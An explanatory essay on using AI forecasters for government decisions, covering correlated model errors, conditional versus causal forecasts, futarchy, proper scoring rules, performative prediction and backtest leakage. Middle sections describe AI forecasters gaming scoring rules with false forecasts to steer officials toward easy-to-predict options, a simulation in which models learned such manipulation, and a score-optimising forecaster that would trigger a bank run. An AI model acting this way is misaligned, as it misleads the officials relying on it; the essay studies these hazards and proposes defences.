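There is little direct evidence on long-run accuracy, and most of it is about people. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Skill therefore helps with more distant events, but even the best forecasters were less accurate the further ahead they looked. Astral Codex Ten mentions a study of 25-year forecasts, also by humans. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, which sells AI forecasts, told the Hindustan Times he thought people were still better than AI at forecasting years ahead. Given his employer, he had no obvious reason to overstate human ability, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test his view rigorously.

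Some long-run questions may stay unpredictable however good AI becomes. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow too quickly. In a 2010 study discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. Daniel Reeves, one of the study's researchers, suspects forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict.

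The essay argues instead that sport is a poor guide, because leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched. Forecasts about hospital policy may have more room to improve than forecasts about football, because hospital policy isn't designed to be unpredictable. The essay puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

### Conditional and unfamiliar questions

The most direct evidence on policy-style questions is unfavourable to AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them in about late 2025. The AI forecasters seemed not to fully understand what it meant to assume that a condition held.

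This result is old for a fast-moving field, since between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the bots at FutureEval closed most of a 20-point gap. The institute's experts expected AI to improve gradually on conditional questions too, but thought it still lagged behind top superforecasters. They declined to guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. For a ministry choosing between two plans, their view is much weaker support for AI forecasting than the contest results.

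The institute is preparing a better test and also plans to use Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times, so they can check the forecast for every option, which a ministry cannot do with surgical centres. They can use the game to find out whether an AI forecaster is much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, but good results would not show that it can predict how surgeons behave.

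Forecasts can also fail on unprecedented events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, that year. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, though some experts count them as one large mistake, because progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others.

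The usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly may fail when the past is a poor guide. Governments often most want a forecast in these cases, such as when a new disease or technology appears. A ministry might try to correct the forecast by telling the system to assume change will be fast. The institute's experts said this doesn't work for questions about AI, because the system raises all its estimates without working through what the assumption implies.

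AI forecasts are now being tested on questions that are more political. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those of the Metaculus community and, for six main events, academic experts. Six events are far too few to show who is more accurate, but the project covers subjects that governments care about.

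### Why ten forecasters may count as one

A government that doubts any one AI system would benefit from consulting ten only if they make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

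At that correlation, averaging three models cuts the variance of the error by only 15%, making them equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Ten models are equivalent to 1.26. Spiro gives about 1.3 for three models, but 1.30 is the limit no matter how many models are averaged.

Part of that correlation comes from the events themselves rather than from how the models reason. When an event that everyone thought unlikely happens, every forecaster's error moves in the same direction. If two people each picked random numbers between 40% and 60% on questions where half the events happen, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99, even though their guesses were unrelated. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be comparable. The calculation still shows that adding models would barely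 improve the Brier score, but not how much of the models' error is a shared mistake and how much is shared bad luck.

Spiro's study offers better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove a bias they all have. If such a bias raised the forecasts for Plan A and Plan B equally, the ministry would still pick the better plan, but it might spend money on a plan that was unlikely to reach its target.

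*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models gave the same wrong answer. They did so more often than chance would explain, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models had more correlated errors, possibly in part because the questions that good models still get wrong are the misleading ones.

Spiro used older models without internet search and asked them for only a number, without reasoning. Current systems may differ more from one another, especially where companies give them different data. Mantic, for example, gives its AI paywalled datasets. The developer of one open-source bot in FutureEval added Grok because its errors overlapped less with those of the other models.

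FutureEval suggests that using a small team of bots helps, but using a large one doesn't. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. In the summer, the team of ten scored −0.26, but all 274 bots together scored −12.08. Most of that drop probably came from adding weak bots, but it shows that having many AI forecasters doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts.

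Agreement among forecasters can mislead officials more than an average of their forecasts does. Suppose the ministry has no prior reason to favour either plan, each of ten forecasters picks the better one 70% of the time, and all ten pick Plan A. If they judge independently, the probability that Plan A is better is 99.98%. Now suppose that half the time all ten repeat the conclusion of one widely read report, which is itself right 70% of the time. The probability falls to 71%, barely more than for a single forecaster. Ten independent forecasters would rarely all agree, so when all ten do, they are probably repeating the report. If they repeated it only one time in ten, the probability would still be only 76%.

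### When many agencies use the same models

The same problem can affect a whole government. The treasury might check the health ministry's case for Plan A with an AI forecaster from another company, get a similar figure and treat it as confirmation. If both systems run on the same frontier model, or on different models trained on the same articles, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the treasury thinks. The treasury could learn more by asking what evidence each forecast was based on than by buying a third forecast.

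Market prices can also be a hidden common source for AI forecasts that look independent, such as one that relies on Polymarket and one that relies on Kalshi. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky predicts that AI systems will soon dominate both exchanges. If they do, a ministry that compares an AI forecast with a betting price will be comparing two AI forecasts.

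Shared errors also cause organisations to fail at the same time. Imagine ten hospitals that each have a 10% chance of badly underestimating winter admissions. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than half run short of beds in the same winter is about one in 6,800. If they all use one forecaster with the same 10% chance of error, that chance rises to one in ten. Each hospital's own risk is the same in both cases, but when they share a forecaster, a hospital that runs short may have no neighbour with spare beds. Spiro compares this to banks that appear to have spread their risks but use the same risk models and fail together.

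Human advisers are a weaker safeguard if AI has already influenced them. Spiro looked for that influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro found no clear AI effect after accounting for both moving towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Skilled forecasters are also less likely than busy officials to copy a chatbot.

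Even people who never use AI may share some of its biases. Before ChatGPT was released, the Metaculus community tended to overestimate the likelihood of the same kinds of events as the models did, perhaps because the models learned from what people had written. That comparison covered only five subject areas, so it is weak evidence. Surgeons and hospital managers who know things nobody has published would still be a more independent check than another AI forecaster.

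Using one model everywhere will reduce mistakes overall if it is much more accurate than the methods it replaces, and engineers can correct a known fault for every agency at once. If ten hospitals shared a forecaster that underestimated admissions in 3% of winters, they would have fewer shortages in total than if each used a separate one that did so in 10% of winters. But all ten would run short in the same winter, about once every 33 years, and the health service would need spare beds for that year.

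## Whether an accurate forecast shows which policy to choose

Even a forecaster that made no avoidable mistakes could lead a government to the wrong policy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, like the health ministry's question about Plan A and Plan B. This is good advice, but a conditional forecast can be exactly right and still rank the options in the wrong order. The evidence for this is mostly mathematics and thought experiments, plus one betting experiment, some data from a car company and one small simulation.

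### A stimulus that seems to raise unemployment

Suppose a country has a 50% chance of a recession next year. Its government passes a stimulus (extra spending and tax cuts) in 90% of recession years and 10% of other years. The stimulus always reduces unemployment.

| Unemployment | Recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| With the stimulus | 7% | 4.5% |
| Without the stimulus | 8% | 5% |

Nine in ten of the years with a stimulus are recession years, so the conditional forecast with a stimulus is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4.5, or 6.75%. Only one in ten of the years without a stimulus is a recession year, so the forecast without one is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.3%. Both forecasts are correct, and a government that picked the lower number would reject the stimulus. Yet average unemployment would be 5.75% if it passed the stimulus every year and 6.5% if it never did.

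Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(outcome | policy) and the causal one as P(outcome | do(policy)), where "do" means someone imposes the policy whatever the circumstances. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

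The government could ask an AI forecaster what the stimulus would cause. It cannot ask a betting market this, because traders need an outcome that an exchange can check. But developers also need a checkable outcome to score the forecaster. In years with a stimulus, the causal answer of 5.75% has an expected squared error of 1.56, compared with 0.56 for the conditional answer of 6.75%. A forecaster trained on those years would learn to answer 6.75%, even when asked what the stimulus would cause.

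The problem goes away if the forecaster's data show whether a recession is coming. The forecaster would then compare 7% with 8%, or 4.5% with 5%, and rank the stimulus higher either way. The ranking goes wrong only when the government's choice reveals something about the economy that is missing from the forecaster's data.

### The dispute over futarchy

Hanson's markets produce conditional forecasts, so they have the same problem. Dynomight credits *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, with first explaining it in full generality. Dynomight's essay applies it to Hanson's favourite case, the dismissal of a chief executive. Suppose traders hear a rumour that Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, wants to ruin Elon Musk. If she dismissed him, that would suggest the rumour was true and that she might damage Tesla next. The market's forecast of Tesla's share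 price after his dismissal could therefore be low, even if a new chief executive would do a better job.

Hanson agrees that this can happen. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he describes a board that knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The conditional prices then favour keeping the chief executive, even though dismissal is the better choice given what the traders know. He built this example as a worst case and, after trying other combinations, considers the problem rare. In his view, conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision relies on information that the prices don't reflect. He would therefore let the market make the decision or let the decision-makers trade, and would announce the decision time in advance.

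Dynomight replies that putting the market in charge is not enough, and uses two coins to explain why. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B lands the same way up every time, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

Now suppose a trader expects everyone to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and she will collect $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back. She should buy B at any price below $1, although A is more likely to land heads. The same reasoning would apply if B had only a 30% chance of being the coin that always lands heads.

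Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes the background to the dispute on Manifold, a prediction market site. The market revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before closing. Until then, B traded far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the closing prices were right.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson concedes that the early prices were badly biased. He blames the bias on new information arriving after traders set a price but before anyone decides, and he advises avoiding that sequence. A government that doesn't know when it will decide could hold a market just before each possible decision date and include "wait" among the options.

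That answers a harder version of the coin game. Each day, the market has a one in 30 chance of closing without warning and the same chance of revealing the truth about B. Before either happens, a contract on B is worth about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A, so anyone who acted on the final price could flip the worse coin. Hanson's remedy would work for a hospital plan with a fixed decision date, but in a banking crisis a government would need a new set of well-funded markets every day.

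According to a theorem in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, changing the payouts can't solve the problem. Two traders might agree about how a policy would turn out if the market approved it, but disagree about how it would turn out if the market rejected it. The exchange refunds all bets if the market rejects the policy, so both traders should bid the same price even though one of them expects the policy to turn out much worse overall.

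In the comments on that essay, Dynomight asked Hanson whether he was claiming that market prices converge on the causal effect. Hanson answered that they converge on whichever estimate wins bets, and that people should use that estimate to make decisions. The stimulus is a counterexample if officials base their decision on things traders don't know. In that case, 6.75% is the estimate that wins bets, but it would mislead officials who used it to decide.

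A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that a market can lead to a bad choice even when it makes the decision itself and no outsider knows anything the traders don't. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, and each trader knows a little about the economy. If they all believe that the market would approve such a waste only in good times, then approval becomes a sign of good times. This raises the price of contracts that depend on approval, so the market approves the bull even though it makes the country slightly poorer. The market could also reject a bank bailout because approving it would suggest that a crisis was near.

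The essay claims that this would happen by default, but its mathematical model assumes a link between approval and the state of the economy. Its only evidence from practice, which it calls circumstantial, comes from internal markets at Ford on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. The cheaper contracts were greatly overpriced, perhaps because employees took a decision to test a feature as a sign that it was promising. But Ford may have refunded some of the bets on features it never showed to customers, which makes the data hard to interpret.

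A single AI forecaster whose number automatically decides the policy would largely avoid the problem, because the decision depends only on what it has already reported and so gives it no new information. The problem returns if ministers treat the number as advice and then decide using confidential briefings. People who want forecasts to stay advisory could give the forecaster those briefings, but the ministry would then have to share its secrets with whoever runs the system. A pool of AI traders with different data could still have the problem and end up building the bronze bull.

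### Deciding some cases by lottery

If a coin toss determines whether the government passes the stimulus, nobody can infer anything about the economy from the decision. For ordinary decisions, Hanson has suggested that the decision-maker commit to rolling two dice and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to choose the policy. People then look at the forecasts that assume the coin toss chooses the policy. Two ones come up about once in 36 rolls, so a ministry that made forty such decisions a year would leave about one of them to chance.

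He has also proposed randomly rejecting about 5% of the policies that the market approves, since occasionally dropping a good idea does less harm than occasionally adopting a bad one. He admits that this protects only the forecasts of what happens without the policy. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds that it is not always clear which option counts as doing nothing. Rejecting a stimulus in a slump, for example, amounts to a bold decision to let firms fail.

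A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the forecasts would have to apply specifically to the cases decided at random. The arithmetic suggests they would. If a coin toss settles 5% of stimulus decisions and the government makes the rest as before, the share of recessions with a stimulus falls from 90% to 88%. The conditional forecasts become 6.70% with a stimulus and 5.36% without, so the stimulus still looks harmful. The government would have to toss a coin for about two thirds of its decisions before the forecast with a stimulus fell below the forecast without one.

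If the forecasts cover only the cases that the coin toss decides, they are 5.75% and 6.5%, however rare those cases are. But people can manipulate a market that works this way. In an example from the same essay, bets count in only 1% of cases, and officials choose the option with the higher price in about 80% of the others. A contractor called Pork, Inc. pushes up the price of the option that would give it a government contract. It wins the contract 79% of the time and loses its bets only 0.5% of the time, so it could profitably risk almost 160 times the contract's value. Honest traders have little reason to bet against it, because they nearly always get a refund.

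An AI forecaster with no traders would not have this weakness, but a company that slanted the AI's forecasts would also benefit because people could rarely check them.

### Talking down the better option

Lotteries also help with a problem unrelated to hidden information, which is that scoring rules can reward false forecasts. In the waiting-times example, a forecaster under a binding rule could improve its Brier score by giving falsely low forecasts for both hospital plans.

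The Brier score is strictly proper, so a forecaster's expected score gets worse if it reports anything but its real belief. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, contrast this with paying an expert $5 whatever she says. That payment is proper, because she cannot gain by lying, but not strictly proper, because she loses nothing by lying.

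If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The second term is zero only if the forecaster reports its true belief. The first term depends on how predictable the event is, which the forecaster cannot change in an ordinary forecasting contest. But when a government uses the forecast to choose a policy, the report also determines which event gets scored.

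Suppose option A has a 60% chance of success and option B has a 10% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the government chooses A and the forecaster's expected score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the forecaster says that A has a 5% chance and is honest about B, the government chooses B and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the lie improves the forecaster's score, but it cuts the government's chance of success from 60% to 10%.

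*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm about a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. The proof shows that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that the forecaster is honest about the best option and that the decision-maker picks it. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can be used without specifying which outcomes are good.

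Betting markets that refund bets on the rejected option are also unsafe. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company chooses between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade knows that solar's real chance is one third, and agrees with the market about wind.

If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, since she has not improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind is hopeless, the company pays her for the correction and invests in solar, which she knows is the worse project.

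Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker then divides the forecaster's score by the probability that the chosen option had of being selected. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others unless those count for more.

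Suppose the government chooses the better-looking option with 95% probability and the other with 5%. An honest forecaster's expected weighted score is 0.24 + 0.09, or 0.33. If it instead forecasts a 5% chance for A, its expected score worsens to 0.63, even though the government now chooses B 95% of the time. The score on the unlikely option is multiplied by twenty, which exactly offsets how rarely that option is chosen.

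The same weighting would correct the stimulus forecasts. If the government chose by lottery, with a 90% chance of a stimulus in a recession and a 10% chance otherwise, developers could divide each year's result by the probability of the choice made that year. Recession years and other years would then count equally, and the forecast with a stimulus would be 5.75%. Developers can't do this with ordinary political decisions, because nobody knows those probabilities.

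In this example, the lottery reduces the government's chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may also pick the worst option on the list. A smaller lottery reduces the chance of success by less on average, but makes the payments more erratic. If B has a 1% chance of being picked, its score counts a hundred times as much. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party.

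Some options are too dangerous to choose even once in a thousand decisions. A government can exclude them, but then it gets no honest forecasts about them. Hudson also notes that an AI system would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from options that are almost never chosen.

AI forecasters might not exploit any of this, but Hudson suggests that competition could reward those that do. Companies whose systems happened to steer governments towards predictable options would get better scores and could win more customers.

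### Paying for results or for beating a rival

A government could avoid the lottery by asking an expert to choose the option and paying the expert in proportion to how well it turns out. Hudson credits this approach to a 2020 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. An expert who earned £1 million for a success would expect £600,000 from A and £100,000 from B, and so would choose A.

The government would have to assign a numerical value to every outcome it cared about, and it would no longer get the probabilities, which it might need to plan for failure. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or reports. An expert who is paid for shorter waiting lists also gains if someone distorts the waiting-list figures. The payment would give the forecaster a stake in events, which Bengio's design is meant to avoid.

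An expert may already have a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that compensate such an expert when the decision goes against its interests. If the firm that supplies the forecast would earn £200 million under Plan B, the ministry would have to know that and make up the firm's loss when it chose Plan A, so it would be cheaper to ban the firm from bidding.

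Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If they all give the same forecast, they all score zero, so none of them gains by pushing the government towards an option whose outcome is easy to predict. When they disagree about an option, the government believes the most optimistic forecast.

The table compares two forecasters on the same options, A at 60% and B at 10%. The last column gives the expected difference between their Brier scores.

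| Reports | Government chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | A | A tie |
| One says A has a 5% chance | A | The liar loses by 0.30 |
| One says B has a 90% chance | B | The liar loses by 0.64 |
| Both say A has a 5% chance | B | A tie, but either could win by 0.30 by being honest |

Hudson proves that the forecasters reach a stable outcome only when all of them are honest about the best option and the government chooses it. No other kind of symmetric rule can achieve this, so honest advice is unlikely to arise by accident. The method also works for long lists, because the government can repeatedly split the options into two groups, ask which group leads to a better result and discard the other. A thousand draft plans would take about ten rounds.

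The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters make errors, so believing the more optimistic one favours options that are hard to judge. If two forecasters' errors are independent, with a typical size of ten points, the higher forecast will be about 5.6 points too high on average. Hudson shows that a government with exactly two forecasters could use their average instead.

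Competition also doesn't penalise a mistake that both rivals make, and AI forecasters built on similar models may share many mistakes. Two copies of one model could give the same deceptive answer, and neither would correct the other. In the stimulus example, both would give the conditional answer because the competition rewards it.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated user chose an action based on a model's forecasts, and the model could benefit during training from influencing that choice. Models trained in the usual way became more accurate about the actions the user took but much less accurate about the others, and the user's results stopped improving early. Models that competed became more accurate about all the actions, and the user's results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a model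 had already learned. These results are encouraging, but Hudson designed the simulation to make manipulation easy to learn, and nobody appears to have tried the method on real policy forecasts.

### A forecast that starts a bank run

Scoring rules for options don't cover forecasts that change events simply because people hear them. Suppose a central bank publishes the chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. If the published forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 20%. If it is 50% or higher, they panic and the chance is 95%.

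Forecasts of 20% and 95% would both be correct, so an accurate forecaster could publish either. The choice between them would determine whether the bank was likely to survive.

Hudson traces the term "performative prediction" to a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. Researchers distinguish between stable and optimal forecasts. A forecast is performatively stable if it is still the best forecast once people have reacted to it. If q(f) is the true probability after people react to a forecast f, a stable forecast satisfies f = q(f). A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast would get a better expected score after people had reacted to it.

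Both 20% and 95% are stable forecasts. The expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, for the 20% forecast and 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, for the 95% forecast. Lower scores are better, so 95% is the optimal forecast, and a forecaster that chose its forecasts to get the best score would start the run.

If developers kept retraining a forecaster on recent events, its forecasts could settle at either 20% or 95%, and its record would not show that the other figure was possible. If its early forecasts were below 50%, few runs would follow, and retraining would bring the forecasts to 20%. If they were higher, runs would follow nearly every time, and retraining would bring them to 95%.

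Optimal forecasts don't have to be stable. Suppose instead that the chance of a run is 20% plus half the forecast probability. The only stable forecast is 40%, with an expected score of 0.24. A forecast of 0% has a better expected score of 0.20. A forecaster optimised only for its score would therefore give the central bank a forecast of 0%, although the real chance of a run would then be 20%.

Sometimes any forecast would be made wrong by the response to it. Suppose a ministry opens extra hospital beds only when the forecast chance of a shortage is above 50%, and the beds cut the chance from 90% to 10%. A forecast of 90% would be wrong because the ministry would open the beds, and a forecast of 10% would be wrong because it wouldn't. The ministry should ask for one forecast with the extra beds and one without.

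Competition between forecasters could make the bank run more likely if the central bank published the average of their forecasts. Suppose both forecasters put the chance of a run at 20%. If one switches to 95%, the average rises to 57.5%, depositors panic, and the forecaster that switched outscores its rival by 0.56. This doesn't contradict Hudson's proof, which covers forecasts conditional on the decision-maker's actions.

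The central bank could get closer to Hudson's method by treating each possible announcement as an action. It would privately ask competing forecasters how likely a run would be if it published 20%, and how likely if it published 95%. It could then publish 20%, which would be honest and safer, though it would be tempted to publish a falsely low figure such as 5%. It would also have to keep the other answer secret, and people might stop trusting its forecasts if they learned that it chose them for their effects.

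Keeping the whole forecast secret is simpler, but then the public can't check the reasons for a policy, and a leak could cause the panic that the secrecy was meant to prevent. Deposit insurance would probably help more than any scoring rule, because people whose savings are insured have little reason to rush to withdraw them, whatever the forecast is.

### What a ministry could afford

For the waiting-times plans, the cheapest fix is to hire two independent forecasting firms and pay each a fixed fee, adjusted up or down by how much more or less accurate it is than the other. Whatever one firm gains, the other loses, so the total cost stays the same. The ministry could start now, but it could not compare the accuracy of their forecasts for the chosen plan until 2029.

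The ministry might also be able to score forecasts for both plans. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists proxy outcomes, and outcomes that can be observed before the decision, among the known fixes. The ministry could ask the firms to predict how many surgeons would agree to work evenings, then survey the surgeons before choosing a plan. The survey would reveal some false forecasts early, but a firm could correctly predict the surgeons' answers and still slant its forecast of how patients would fare.

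Because the plans are fairly close, a lottery that gave Plan B a 5% chance would lower the expected probability of meeting the target by only 0.7 percentage points, from 62% to 61.3%. A minister would still find the lottery hard to defend in parliament if Plan B was drawn and failed.

She might find it easier to assign the plans to regions at random. If 40 regions took part, half under each plan, and their results varied with a standard deviation of five points for reasons unrelated to the plans, the measured difference between the plans would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The ministry could also check the forecasts for both plans against actual results. But half the regions would spend two years under the worse plan, and the answer would arrive after the ministry wanted to act.

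A lottery over the stimulus would do much more harm to the people who lost. In a country with 30 million workers, withholding the stimulus in a recession would leave 300,000 more of them unemployed. The government could still randomise smaller decisions, such as which towns receive the money first. This would show how spending affects a town, though not how a national stimulus affects interest rates or confidence.

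No government would decide at random whether to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, another of Dynomight's examples. If Donald Trump ordered one, the order would suggest that he was more willing to take other risks, and a forecast of nuclear war conditional on the order would include those risks too. Officials can ask the forecaster to separate the effect of the no-fly zone from what the order reveals about Trump, but they have no past cases to check its answer against. Dynomight would still run more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to consider sceptically.

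## Whether such a system can be tested before it is relied on

Nobody can check a forecast about a no-fly zone over Ukraine against earlier ones there. Hospital schemes are more common, so the health ministry can test an AI forecaster on earlier schemes before letting it choose between Plan A and Plan B. The quickest tests take an afternoon. In the most demanding, a small organisation lets the system make some of its real decisions. The evidence is fairly direct, because researchers have audited the quick tests and a few online organisations have run the demanding ones, although those organisations relied on traders in betting markets rather than AI forecasters.

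### Backtests on events that are already over

In a backtest, the tester picks a past date, asks the forecaster about later events and compares its answers with what happened. A ministry could test a forecaster on fifty old waiting-list schemes in an afternoon. The scores are informative only if the forecaster doesn't already know how the schemes turned out, which is surprisingly hard to ensure.

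Many testers rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked this method on about 390 Metaculus questions with known answers. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page that passed the filter revealed the answer. These pages included a list of missile tests that was published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war also more or less settled whether there would be a war by 2024.

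El Lahib and colleagues then gave one model different sets of pages for 93 questions.

| Pages the model could read | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Pages with no later information | 0.242 |
| Pages with strong hints or the answer itself | 0.108 |

The leaks made a model that was barely better than always answering 50% look excellent. All 93 questions had a page that revealed the answer, so leaks probably inflate scores less in an ordinary backtest.

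Search engines rank old pages by what matters today, so their results can leak information about later events even when a date filter excludes newer pages. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018. The results featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

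The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 only in 2026, so a "yes" could not be known yet. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset. A ministry would make the same mistake if it asked whether an old scheme would collapse before 2035, since only a collapse could have settled the question by now.

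The outcome may also be in the model's training data. That data probably covers the British probation reform of 2014, for example, and telling the model to ignore it is not enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) finds that a model told to ignore what it learned is a poor substitute for one that was never trained on the information. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) describes the same instruction as a common trick in economic forecasting.

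Testers usually look for memorised answers by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on events after their training ended, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier of these events, a pattern testers would usually take as a sign of memorisation. This happens because models know more about the months close to the end of their training. Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest's scores alone cannot separate this legitimate knowledge from memorised answers, however many questions it includes.

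Even a vague memory of the outcome can make a forecaster look much more accurate than it is. If, without that memory, it would have given a 40% chance to a scheme that succeeded, its squared error would be 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Backtests can still be useful if the tester has something to compare them with. Zhang and Stadie suggest comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier, or looking for a sudden jump in accuracy at the date when training ended. With these methods they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that had looked suspicious. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) deal with the search problem by using a frozen copy of the discussion site Reddit. Their models answer questions from old betting markets and can read only posts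 from before the forecast date. To do the same, a ministry would have to build its own archive of what people knew about each hospital scheme at the time.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Consistency checks are as easy to run as backtests and don't require known outcomes. If a forecaster gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same American presidential election, at least one of those probabilities is too high, whoever wins. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such contradictions by the profit a bettor could make from them. In a simple version, the bettor charges the forecaster 60p for a contract on each party that pays £1 if that party wins. The bettor collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1, making a profit of at least 20p.

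The ministry could check its 2028 forecasts for contradictions today. If the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the ministry adopts Plan A, and a 62% chance that Plan A reaches the target if adopted, it should give a 31% chance that both happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested a range of models against ten such rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, broke the rule about conditional forecasts in 41% of cases on one set of questions and 66% on another. They counted only contradictions at least as bad as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110%.

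Newer models do better, at least on some checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on two simple kinds of consistency. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally broke the rules of probability when updating their beliefs, but improved greatly when they could reason at length and run code. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, still found contradictions in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and point out that such systems usually answer each question separately.

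It is less clear that consistent forecasters are accurate. In the 2024 tests, models that broke the conditional rule less often also had better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. But these correlations may reflect the fact that better models tend to do better at everything, and consistency on some other rules was almost useless for predicting accuracy. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, they did not become reliably more accurate.

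Yuan and colleagues had more success by training a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and reconcile them. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. When the second model was not given the reasoning, most of the improvement in accuracy disappeared. This suggests that a contradiction is most useful as a prompt to look at the evidence again.

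A failed check proves that something is wrong with the forecaster, but passing does little to show that it is reliable. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the ten rules. A forecaster that favoured Plan B could also pass if it raised all its forecasts about Plan B together.

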